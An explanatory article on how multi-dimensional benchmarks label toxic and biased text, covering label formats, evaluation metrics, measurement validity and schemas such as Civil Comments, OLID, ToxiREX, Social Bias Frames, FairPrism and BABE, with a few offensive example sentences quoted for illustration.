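# Multi-dimensional labelled benchmarks for toxicity and bias in text: design and validity

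## What is a multi-dimensional benchmark for toxic and biased text?

A benchmark for toxic or biased text is a collection of labelled texts that researchers use to test detectors. A detector is any system that assigns toxicity or bias labels to a text, from a small classifier to a prompted language model. In a multi-dimensional benchmark, each text has several labels, one for each property, such as insult, threat or stereotyping. Websites use detectors to moderate comments. AI developers use them to remove toxic text from training data and to grade what their language models write.

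Suppose someone posts this comment under an article on online banking: "You clown. Old people like you should stay away from computers." Five raters answer yes or no for the comment on each of five dimensions, which are properties labelled separately. The raters follow a schema, which defines the dimensions, lists the permitted answers and sets any rules that link the dimensions, such as a rule that every threat counts as toxic. A detector then scores the comment from 0 to 1 on each dimension, and the tester counts every score of 0.5 or more as a yes.

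| Dimension | Raters who said yes | Soft label | Reference label | Detector's score | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | yes | 0.91 | yes |
| Insult | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| Threat | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | no | 0.03 | no |
| Identity attack | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.35 | no |
| Stereotype | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | no | 0.62 | yes |

The reference label is the answer counted as correct in the test, and here it follows the majority. The soft label records the share of raters who said yes, so it distinguishes the unanimous verdict on toxicity from the narrow one on identity attack. Measured against the reference labels, the detector gets three dimensions right, misses the identity attack and wrongly flags a stereotype. The raters split three to two on both dimensions it got wrong, so two of the five agreed with the detector each time. It is hard to tell from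 these numbers whether the detector failed or the majority vote discarded a reasonable difference of opinion.

Real benchmarks follow much the same route. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how toxic Reddit's arguments about AI are, using some 335,000 posts. Three team members first labelled a sample of 766 posts by hand. They marked each post as toxic or not and, if toxic, named its main target, such as AI companies or people who oppose AI. Their schema included rules for borderline cases. For example, harsh criticism of an AI company counted as toxic only if it was rude or insulting. The three settled disagreements by discussion instead of by vote. Eight language models and two simpler systems then labelled the same posts, and the model that came closest to the human labels was used to label the rest.

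### Toxicity, hate speech and two kinds of bias

Toxicity is a loose term for rude, disrespectful or otherwise harmful language, and each corpus defines it differently. Zhang and colleagues used the definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, under which a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make readers leave a discussion.

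Hate speech is narrower because it must target a group. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that covers language that attacks or belittles a group, or incites hatred or violence against it, because of a characteristic such as religion, national origin or sexual orientation. "You clown" is toxic but not hate speech. The remark about old people is less clear, since researchers disagree over whether hate speech can target any group or only certain protected ones. The definition also includes subtle and humorous forms, so a hateful text may contain no rude words.

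Bias in a text means stereotyping, demeaning or slanted content, and it can be polite. "Women make excellent assistants because they never mind taking orders" would pass most filters for rudeness. Detector bias, by contrast, is a systematic difference in a detector's errors between texts that mention, or come from, different groups. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man", which contains no bias, came out as toxic. A detector could be good at finding stereotypes and still make this kind of mistake.

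### Label formats

A multi-class scheme puts each text into exactly one category. Davidson and colleagues, for example, sorted about 25,000 tweets in 2017 into hate speech, offensive language and neither. A single category cannot capture a tweet that insults a woman for her sex and religion and also threatens her. A multi-label scheme labels each dimension separately, as in the invented example.

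Bäumler and colleagues describe two standard ways to convert one format into the other, and both have drawbacks. Developers can treat every combination of labels as a category, but five yes/no dimensions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and many will contain only a few texts. Or they can train a separate yes/no classifier for each dimension, but this ignores the links between dimensions (for example, threats are usually also toxic).

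Yes/no answers also don't record degree. An ordinal rating records some of it with ranked steps, such as 1 to 5, where a 4 is worse than a 3 but the steps are not known to be equal in size. A continuous score can fall anywhere in a range, usually from 0 to 1, but the same number can mean different things. The 0.6 for identity attack in the table is a share of raters, which doesn't measure severity, since all five raters can agree that a very mild insult is an insult. A 0.6 from a detector is the detector's own output and need not match any share of people. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how language models respond to forbidden requests, combines refusal, specificity and convincingness into one score between 0 and 1.

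Most early work treated hate speech as a single yes/no question, and the corpora came largely from social media. By 2016 some researchers were sorting tweets into racism, sexism or neither. A public competition in 2018 provided about 313,000 Wikipedia comments with six labels that could occur together, and its 2019 successor, Civil Comments, provided about 1.8 million comments with scores from 0 to 1. Bäumler and colleagues found 28 English or partly English datasets from 2016 to 2023 suited to multi-label work, twelve of them drawn from Twitter. Benchmarks also began to test text written by language models. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, consists of sentence openings for language models to complete, and the results are scored with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues count 61 papers that used Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, to evaluate language models. Newer benchmarks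 often use another language model for the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compare five that do so, of which three give yes/no verdicts, one a rating from 1 to 5 and one a score from 0 to 1.

### Precision, recall, F1 and the area under the curve

The usual measures of a detector all start from a count of hits and misses. The detector that Zhang and colleagues chose was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the ratios they report for toxicity correspond to these counts, give or take a post:

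| | Raters: toxic | Raters: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: toxic | 89 | 33 | 122 |
| Detector: not toxic | 23 | 621 | 644 |
| Total | 112 | 654 | 766 |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were right: 89 of 122, or 0.73. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the detector caught: 89 of 112, or 0.79. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

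which gives 0.76 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A detector with perfect precision that caught only a tenth of the toxic posts would have an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would credit it with 0.55.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, looks simpler but is misleading when toxic texts are rare. Their prevalence in this sample (the share of texts that carry the label) was 14.6%, so a program that never labelled anything toxic would be right on 654 of 766 posts, an accuracy of 0.85. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts but scored only 0.86, because about half of the posts it flagged were not toxic. Another model, GLM-4-32B, missed 62% of the toxic posts and scored 0.89. A moderation team that can check every flagged post might well prefer GPT-5-mini, but a site that deletes flagged posts automatically would not. F1 gives precision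 and recall equal weight, often without anyone having deliberately decided how much each kind of mistake matters.

A detector that returns a score produces a different table of counts at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds by plotting recall against the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that are flagged (33 of 654, or 5%, in the table above), as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly drawn toxic text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

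The area under the ROC curve does not depend on any one threshold and, unlike precision, does not change merely because toxic texts become rarer. It is therefore useful for comparing detectors across collections, but a poor guide to how many false alarms a moderator will see.

### From concept to score

All of these figures are calculated by treating the reference labels as correct. Whether the labels are in fact valid is a measurement question that social scientists have dealt with for decades, since concepts such as democracy and social status can't be measured directly either. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out a chain with four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it to the evaluation of generative AI and use language that demeans social groups, a form of bias in text, as their running example.

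The chain starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by "demeaning" any group. Researchers narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they will measure. In the example, they pick certain groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and list the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning a group, such as equating its members with animals, objects or a disease. Next they build an instrument by choosing raters, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, running pilot studies and fixing a rule for combining the raters' answers. Finally they apply the instrument to texts and get scores, here the number of such patterns in each text.

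Errors can occur at each step, and they are easy to overlook when a team goes straight from the concept to the instrument. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) trace many harms of computer systems to a mismatch between a construct and how the builders measure it. For example, US health programmes used a model to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted future costs instead of needs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs than other patients with the same needs, so the model missed many of them. Toxicity measurement has a similar problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API's public definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to make people leave the discussion, while the instructions for its raters accepted either one.

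Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed how much the scoring procedure alone can change a score. They collected replies from 13 language models to the prompts of five benchmarks, then scored every reply with all five benchmarks' procedures. Of the replies to ForbiddenQuestions prompts, 97% counted as unsafe under that benchmark's own procedure, which treats almost any answer as a violation. About 12% of the same replies counted as unsafe under JailbreakBench's procedure, which looks for specific harmful detail.

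Some researchers disagree about what a validity check should cover. Adcock and Collier separate disputes about the concept from whether scores fit the chosen definition, while Wallach and colleagues would examine both. The wider view seems better for toxic text, because a team can apply a poor definition faithfully and produce a benchmark that consistently measures the wrong thing.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

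Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim made with a score. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who label data or manage such work. They found that teams rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but raters can also agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way, or because none of them knows a particular coded slur and they all label it harmless.

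Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Several kinds of evidence can support it. Content evidence shows whether the schema covers the whole construct and nothing else. In the example of demeaning text, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it omits a more surprising pattern, calling them "inspirational".

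Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measurements of the same construct, provided those measurements are sound. Hartmann and colleagues argue that if a detector was trained on labels made under the same scheme as the benchmark's, a good match shows that the detector follows the scheme but is no evidence that the scheme captures toxicity.

Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not track something they should be distinct from. For example, scores for demeaning text should differ from scores for text that is merely hostile or gloomy, even if the two overlap. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured both convergent and discriminant evidence by ranking their 13 models separately for each type of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.842, slightly above the 0.813 between fraud and other harms within the same benchmark. For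 hate, harassment and violence, the correlation was 0.387 across benchmarks and 0.719 with other harms within the same benchmark. A model's rank on hate therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on anything specific to hate. They matched the categories by name only and call the analysis exploratory, so "hate" may simply cover different things in different benchmarks. That would still make it hard to compare published hate scores from different benchmarks.

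Predictive evidence links the scores to something outside the labelling, such as how readers behave. If toxic comments are those that make people leave, removing them should keep people around. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds led users to spend less time there. Time on a feed is not quite the same as staying in one discussion, so I don't think this refutes the definition, but its assumption about readers looks doubtful. A high F1 on new comments from the same corpus cannot replace this kind of evidence, because the training and test labels come from the same schema.

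## Which kinds of toxicity are labelled, and how are the categories defined?

Designers of a schema choose which properties raters will look for and how the questions about them are related. The simplest design is a flat list, in which raters judge each dimension independently. Some designers add follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, or label two constructs separately. Others have raters write down what a comment implies before they classify it.

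### Jigsaw's flat lists

Jigsaw's 2018 competition used six yes/no labels for Wikipedia comments: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. For its successor, Civil Comments, Jigsaw kept much the same list but renamed identity hate to identity attack and added a label for sexually explicit content.

Civil Comments raters labelled comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The published score is the share of raters who found the comment toxic, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, a searchable copy of the data.

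For 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments, raters also recorded which groups the comment refers to, choosing from options under gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. The options for religion, for example, were Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other. Raters could catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Borkan and colleagues kept the list short so that raters would be accurate and each group would have enough comments. The list doesn't include age, so the remark about old people in the online banking example would get no identity label.

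These identity labels exist for measuring detector bias, and they record which groups a comment mentions, whether or not it attacks them. Of the comments that mention homosexual people, 28.4% are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. Some of these toxic comments presumably attack gay people, while others might insult an opponent of gay marriage. Both kinds would be labelled as toxic and as mentioning homosexual people, so only the identity attack label could distinguish them.

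### OLID's three steps

The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) labels tweets at three levels, which Zampieri and colleagues set out in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019). At level A, raters decide whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, they decide at level B whether it contains a targeted insult or threat, or only untargeted swearing. If it has a target, they decide at level C whether that is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event. OLID has 13,241 training tweets and 860 test tweets, according to *SOLID* (2020), which describes a larger successor.

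Every tweet has exactly one of five possible outcomes. This spares raters work and rules out contradictions, such as a threat that nobody marked as offensive. But threats and insults share a label, and raters must choose a single target for a tweet that insults both a journalist and her religion. The later levels also have fewer tweets. *SOLID* reports a substantial class imbalance at every level, with the worst at level B.

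Descriptions of the group label differ too. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), the report of a competition that reused the schema, defines a group by ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, religious belief or another common characteristic. *SOLID* has nearly the same list but calls the category hate speech. Hugging Face's documentation for *OLID* adds political affiliation. With that addition, a researcher who used the label to measure hate speech would also count insults to party supporters, which many definitions of hate speech exclude.

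### Incivility and intolerance, intent and impact

A single label for offensive language can't separate rudeness from hostility towards a group. For example, "Where the hell is my visa?" is at most uncivil, while "Immigrants should not be allowed to rent homes here" is intolerant even though it contains no rude words. In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) labelled more than 40,000 American and British tweets about immigration with six labels for different aspects of incivility and intolerance. They argue that most datasets reduce complex concepts to a yes/no label. Models trained on their finer labels matched or beat others on benchmark datasets.

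Treating related constructs as the same can lead to inaccurate measurements. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with human labels for political incivility in tweets from the US Congress. The F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, draw a different line, between why someone posts hate speech and what harm it may do. Their dataset, I2-Hate, has seven labels for intent:

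- affective aggression (an outburst of anger)
- derisive trolling (provocation for fun)
- dominance and subjugation (degrading a group to assert power over it)
- ideological expression (stating a hateful belief)
- performative reinforcement (winning approval from like-minded people)
- strategic incitement (mobilising or polarising people for a political goal)
- threat and intimidation

Another eight labels cover impact:

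- psychological harm
- stigmatisation and dehumanisation
- normalisation of prejudice
- glorification of hate
- incitement to violence
- incitement to discrimination or exclusion
- disruption of public discourse
- misinformation

A post can have several labels of each kind, and the totals work out at 1.1 intents and 1.8 impacts per post.

The distinction could help moderators, who may want to treat an ignorant remark differently from a planned campaign. However, raters have to infer both motive and harm from the same few lines of text. Bäumler and colleagues point out that definitions of hate speech focus on the author's intention, the content or the effect on victims, and that a text often contains too little information to judge intention or effect. They therefore prefer definitions based on content and form.

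The I2-Hate guidelines give raters cues for choosing labels. For example, an appeal to share a post before it gets censored suggests "strategic incitement", while a flat statement that a group is inferior suggests "ideological expression". But some cues apply to both intent and impact. Calls for violence are a sign of both "threat and intimidation" and "incitement to violence", and 370 of the 445 posts with the first label also have the second. Misinformation is listed as a sign of "strategic incitement", and 506 of the 753 posts with that label also have the "misinformation" label. Singhal and Joshi call intent and impact largely independent, which seems fair for most pairs of labels, but the strongest links may partly come from how the categories were written.

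I2-Hate also contains only hateful posts, so it can't test whether a detector distinguishes hate from harmless text. Singhal and Joshi describe the dataset inconsistently, giving the number of posts as 3,296 in most places and 2,408 in one, and describing the raters both as computer science students and as mental health professionals. They collected only posts that attack groups, yet one of their two definitions of psychological harm refers to distress in a targeted individual.

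### ToxiREX's 25 questions

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, try to capture toxicity that depends on context or lies in what a comment implies. Their test set has just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Three raters per comment read it within its thread and worked through up to 25 questions:

| Questions | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Whether the comment might be toxic, whether it is counter-speech, and whether only its wording is toxic | Yes or no ("yes/maybe" for the first) |
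| 4–5 | What its main toxic implication is | One written sentence, or "different kind of toxicity" |
| 6–9 | Whom the implication is about | The author's own side, another participant, an outside individual, another group or none of these; then the group's name and type and the relevant words |
| 10–13 | Whether it compares them with someone else | The same choices, or no comparison |
| 14–15 | What it is about | Circumstances, harm, nature, dehumanisation, behaviour and beliefs, a general comparison, or unclear; then the relevant words |
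| 16–19 | Its tone and timing | Positive, neutral or negative; stereotype or not; sarcasm or not; past, present or future |
| 20–25 | How far the author believes it, wants it and is responsible for it; how far the public believes and wants it; how far an expert would believe it | Very low to very high, or not applicable |

A rater stops early if the comment isn't toxic, if only its wording is toxic, or if it has no toxic implication. Otherwise, researchers can combine the rater's answers into conventional categories. A threat, for instance, is a comment whose author intends something bad to happen to a person or group in the future. Praise can also be toxic. The claim that one ethnic group is cleverer than others is positive about that group, so Schouten and colleagues count it as language of inferiority only if an expert would disbelieve it.

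This makes it possible to apply a website's own definition of a threat without relabelling the data, as long as the definition uses only these elements. However, the questionnaire is long, and its early exits leave few answers to the later questions.

### One comment under three schemas

One ToxiREX thread follows a news item about Ukrainians who joined the Pride parade in Warsaw. A user asks, "Why do the Ukrainians think it's okay to participate in a protest" in a country that isn't theirs, and adds that people who are there only because of the war have no reason to protest. The comment contains no slur, swearing or threat.

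In the table below, the ToxiREX entry is the published consensus of the raters. The other two follow from applying the written definitions.

| Schema | Toxic or offensive? | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Raters could easily split: polite wording, but arguably "unreasonable" | No threat or obscenity; identity attack debatable; no identity option for nationality |
| OLID | Depends on whether a veiled offence counts | If yes: targeted, group. If no: none |
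| ToxiREX | Yes, through an implication | Ukrainian refugees in Poland behave badly compared with Polish citizens; the author believes this and doesn't want it to be so |

The OLID label depends on which definition the raters follow. The original paper's definition includes "veiled" offences, while the shorter one in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* mentions only inappropriate language, insults and threats. In Civil Comments, a rater might tick "other race or ethnicity" for Ukrainians or leave the identity questions blank. Labels also depend on context, because raters can't tell from the comment alone that the protest was a Pride parade.

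ToxiREX also has a lower threshold for a "yes", since its first question is whether a comment *might* come across as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards someone. A majority of raters answered yes for 34% to 53% of comments, depending on the language, compared with 8% in Civil Comments. Part of that gap comes from selection, because Schouten and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick threads that probably contained toxicity. Even so, a detector's prediction for this comment could be right under one schema and wrong under another because the definitions differ.

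### Overlap, coverage and severity

Labels that can overlap suit hateful texts, and sometimes the law too. Bäumler and colleagues note that several provisions of German criminal law can apply to the same post. But allowing overlap doesn't make the boundaries between categories clear. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that people who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

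It also matters whether the list is meant to be complete. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for defining each attribute in one sentence without explaining how the attributes differ, how they relate to toxicity as a whole or whether they cover all of it. If raters call a comment toxic but choose no subtype, readers can't tell whether the list has a gap or the raters were unsure. Condescension is a likely gap. The dataset in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) has labels for condescension, sarcasm, dismissiveness, unfair generalisations, hostility and antagonism, and a separate label for whether the comment belongs in a healthy conversation.

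ToxiREX has explicit options for content that doesn't fit its main categories. About 6% of the implications its raters described were too general or unclear for those categories, or had no positive, neutral or negative rating. This suggests good coverage, but the figure excludes comments that raters had already set aside as a different kind of toxicity.

Moderators often need to know how bad a comment is, since that can decide between a warning and a suspended account. Designers have handled severity in several ways:

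- The Wikipedia set has a separate label, "severe toxic".
- Civil Comments builds severity into the answers for toxicity, but a score that is simply a share of raters loses the difference between "Toxic" and "Very Toxic".
- *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* uses steps from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".
- The Measuring Hate Speech corpus combines answers to ten questions into one scale.

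OLID has no severity rating, and none of ToxiREX's 25 questions is about severity. Counting labels is a poor substitute, because a death threat may have fewer labels than a rambling insult.

In a schema with steps, a "no" at the first step also means that the later labels are never recorded. A rater who finds the comment about the Ukrainians inoffensive still knows which group it is about, but cannot record that in OLID. A blank at level C can mean that the tweet was inoffensive or that it was offensive without a target, so it would be a mistake to treat all blanks as "no target".

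The three ToxiREX raters split on the opening question for about 42% of comments, so at least one of them skipped the remaining questions. All three found an implication to describe in only about 7% of comments. Results for the later dimensions that rely on all three raters therefore cover a small and probably unrepresentative part of the collection. With a flat list, raters can answer every question even if they don't find the comment toxic. This takes longer, but it records cases where a rater sees an insult and still considers the comment acceptable.

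### Jigsaw's definition and its instructions

Clear categories are of little use if raters and users read different definitions. Hartmann and colleagues found this mismatch at Jigsaw, where the public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the instructions for raters accepted either.

Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are rude, 15 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both. Under the public definition, which requires both, 10 comments are toxic. Under the instructions, which require only one, 25 are toxic (20 + 15 − 10). Of the extra 15, ten are rude but unlikely to drive people away, such as friends swearing at each other over a football match. The other five are polite but likely to drive people away, such as a calm suggestion that women have nothing to add to the topic. A detector trained on these labels will tend to flag both kinds, which would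 be false alarms for a website that relied on the public definition.

The wording also varies over who is supposed to leave. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) refers to language likely to make "someone" leave, while Jigsaw's slides, published by the conference organiser Data Council, use "you". Raters can answer the "you" version from their own reaction, but the "someone" version requires them to guess how other people would react. The answers could differ a lot because readers react differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which toxic Twitter conversations tended to attract larger and deeper trees of replies than others. The same comment evidently repels some readers and attracts others, so they argue that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

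### Do trained detectors follow the definition?

Even if raters follow a definition faithfully, a model trained on their labels may not learn it. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested this for six English hate speech datasets. They split each published definition into parts, such as which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups like men and white people, whether stereotypes or slurs count, and whether the definition mentions incitement to violence. Then they trained two language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a collection of 2,968 simple test sentences, plus cases of their own. Because the sentences are so simple, they expected at least 80% accuracy on every part that a definition covers.

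| Dataset | What the definition covers | What the trained models did |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Most parts; dominant groups excluded | Did well on most parts but wrongly flagged attacks on white people as hate speech |
| Talat and Hovy | Racism and sexism; dominant groups excluded | Did badly on race, gender and nationality |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Most parts; dominant groups included | Missed many attacks, including those on men |
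| Davidson | Incitement to violence and hate, group insults | Did well on violence only |
| Founta | Target groups, incitement to hate, group insults | Average on hate and insults, with many false alarms |
| HateXplain | Target groups, including dominant ones | Missed most hate speech |

The training texts explain some of these failures. In the Talat and Hovy dataset, which is meant to cover racism, only 64 training tweets contain the word "black", and raters marked 11 of them as racist. In Measuring Hate Speech, one comment that calls men trash counts as hateful, while two similar ones do not.

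The label format contributed as well. Davidson, Founta and HateXplain have a separate class for offensive or abusive texts that aren't hate speech. When Khurana and colleagues removed this class before training, accuracy rose on most parts, so the models had probably been putting some hate speech in it. Models did no better on another dataset when its definition resembled that of the dataset they were trained on.

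These results show a mismatch, but not always where it arose. Only one of the six datasets had public guidelines for raters, so raters for the other five may have worked from different instructions, as Jigsaw's did. The models are also old and small by current standards. The dataset with the best result shares authors with HateCheck, although few of its texts overlap with the test.

Newer language models can read a definition directly, but they don't necessarily apply it as trained raters do. Singhal and Joshi gave four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full I2-Hate definitions with their indicators. The best F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.64 for intent and 0.58 for impact. Much smaller models trained on the labelled posts reached 0.90 and 0.83. The large models applied far too many labels, and the original raters often disagreed with their choices. The raters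 had trained for two weeks and settled unclear cases in discussion, so they probably shared unwritten conventions about when a label applies. A model trained on their labels can learn these conventions, including any that contradict the definitions.

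## How is bias in a text labelled?

Most of the schemas described so far are about rudeness or hostility. Bias needs its own dimensions, because a polite sentence can carry a stereotype and an obscene one may carry none:

| | No stereotype | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean wording** | "The shop opens at nine on Sundays." | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." |
| **Obscene wording** | "This printer is a piece of shit." | "Men are shit at remembering birthdays." |

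*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses a remark about hiring more women as its first example, because most listeners will infer from it that women are less qualified.

Rudeness and stereotypes can also harm different people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) lists six things that designers of a benchmark should specify: how they define the harm; whether it concerns a group's image, its share of resources or how well a system works for it; whether a single text can cause it; in what context it occurs; who suffers it; and which groups they compare. Perspective API defines toxicity by its effect on readers, who may leave a discussion, but a stereotype can harm the people it describes even if none of them reads it. Rauh and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 language model benchmarks they compared deal with harm to the people a text is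 about. Many such benchmarks nevertheless score text with Perspective API.

### Social Bias Frames

Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 English posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, including almost 14,000 from three Reddit forums for offensive jokes. For each post, three crowdworkers from the US or Canada answered the questions below. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement. It is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

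| Question | Answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| "Could this post be considered offensive, disrespectful, or toxic to anyone/someone?" | Yes, maybe, no | 0.51 |
| "Was the intent of this post to be offensive/disrespectful to anyone?" | Definitely or probably, yes or no | 0.46 |
| "Does this post contain or allude to sexual content/acts?" | Yes, maybe, no | 0.62 |
| Whether it could offend a group or only insults an individual | Group or individual | 0.48 |
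| "Which identity group is referred to in this post?" | Chosen from a list or written in | 0.50 |
| "What aspect/stereotype/characteristic of this group (often unfairly assumed) is referenced or implied" | Two to four short phrases | None given |
| Whether the author seems to belong to the group | Yes, maybe, no | 0.17 |

For example, for a tweet that jokes about Korean artists' names, the target was "Korean folks" and the implied statement was that they "have weird names". The corpus has roughly 32,000 different implied statements about 1,414 groups.

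As in OLID, raters who find a post inoffensive skip the questions about groups, so polite stereotypes like the remark about hiring are the most likely to go unlabelled. The phrase "to anyone/someone" probably reduces this problem by prompting raters to consider other people's reactions as well as their own.

Implied statements were also much harder to detect than offensiveness. Sap and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on their data. The model reached an F1 of 0.79 for offensiveness, but often wrote a generic stereotype about the group instead of what the post implied. It found no target in a post complaining about all-female casts.

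### FairPrism

Social Bias Frames has one field for everything a post implies about a group. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) splits this into two dimensions, stereotyping and demeaning. Stereotyping text applies a widely held overgeneralisation, which may be flattering, to a group or someone presumed to belong to it. Demeaning text insults or disrespects such a group or person, or damages their reputation.

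FairPrism consists of 5,000 English texts that GPT-3 and other language models of the time wrote in response to human input. Half are replies, as in a chat, and half continue the human's text. The inputs came from existing collections and concern gender or sexuality. Three raters from a pool of 206 crowdworkers judged each example. They rated first the human input and then the model's text as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" stereotyping, and did the same for demeaning. They also recorded which group the text targeted and whether the model agreed with, disagreed with or ignored any harm in the input.

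Repeating a stereotype to criticise it doesn't count as stereotyping. In one example, a person writes that they don't get why people say women should stay in the kitchen, and the model confirms the stereotype by replying that women are nurturing and that it's a domestic job. In another, someone writes "You're too pretty to be gay" and the model answers "Thank you!" A rater would find nothing wrong with that answer without seeing the message before it.

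Fleisig and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, but they release every rater's answers, so users can calculate one. They chose raters to resemble the US population, except that they accepted only people who said that gender is different from sex assigned at birth, to make sure that raters could recognise transphobic content. The choice of raters therefore partly determines what counts as "demeaning" in this dataset.

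### BEADs

*BEADS* (Raza, Rahman and Zhang, 2024) is a dataset of 50,000 records taken from seven earlier datasets and from Google News. GPT-4 labelled the records for bias, toxicity and sentiment, marked the biased words, named the kind of bias and wrote neutral versions of biased texts. For example, in the sentence "Women are overreacting bossy managers", it marked "overreacting" and "bossy managers". Twelve experts reviewed all of GPT-4's labels and settled unclear cases by consensus. *BEADS* reports no agreement figure. Because the experts started from GPT-4's answers, their approval is weaker evidence than independent labels would be.

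Raza and colleagues' guidelines asked reviewers to identify prejudice against people, or unfair preference for them, based on traits like religion or age, and to rate it as slight, moderate or severe. Elsewhere, they define bias as discriminatory, offensive, hateful or harmful language towards social groups, which overlaps heavily with toxicity. Their list of bias types also includes partisan bias, news framing and confirmation bias, none of which has to involve a social group. One of their biased examples is "The managers were all men and displayed strong leadership." If this is true of the managers in question, the sentence doesn't seem to fit either definition.

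### BABE and other corpora of media bias

In research on news, bias usually means slant. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, study slant through word choice, where a writer picks one of several possible terms for the same thing. BABE, short for "Bias Annotations By Experts", has 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 US news platforms. Its raters have three tasks, in this order:

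1. Mark the words or phrases that induce bias.
2. Label the whole sentence "biased" or "non-biased".
3. Label it "opinionated", "factual" or "mixed".

Five master's students with training and at least six months' experience in the field labelled each sentence. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.40 for bias and 0.60 for opinion, compared with about zero in two earlier crowdsourced corpora of news sentences.

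For 1,700 of the sentences, there are also labels from crowdworkers, which Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *MBIC*, had collected with the same three tasks. The comparison used eight experts and ten crowdworkers per sentence:

| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for bias | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Sentences labelled biased | 44% | 60% |
| Words labelled biased | 1,530 | 3,283 |

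*An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), an account by the lead author of both corpora, attributes the difference to crowdworkers' trouble with the concept of media bias, even after detailed instructions. That is plausible, but the experts also discussed their labels weekly for the first three weeks, and the team kept a label only if the rater could explain it. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from a standard they developed together. In MBIC, agreement was also higher among crowdworkers with similar politics, especially liberals, so part of the disagreement was political. If the aim is to predict what ordinary readers will perceive as biased, the crowd's 60% may be the more relevant figure, although this crowd leaned liberal.

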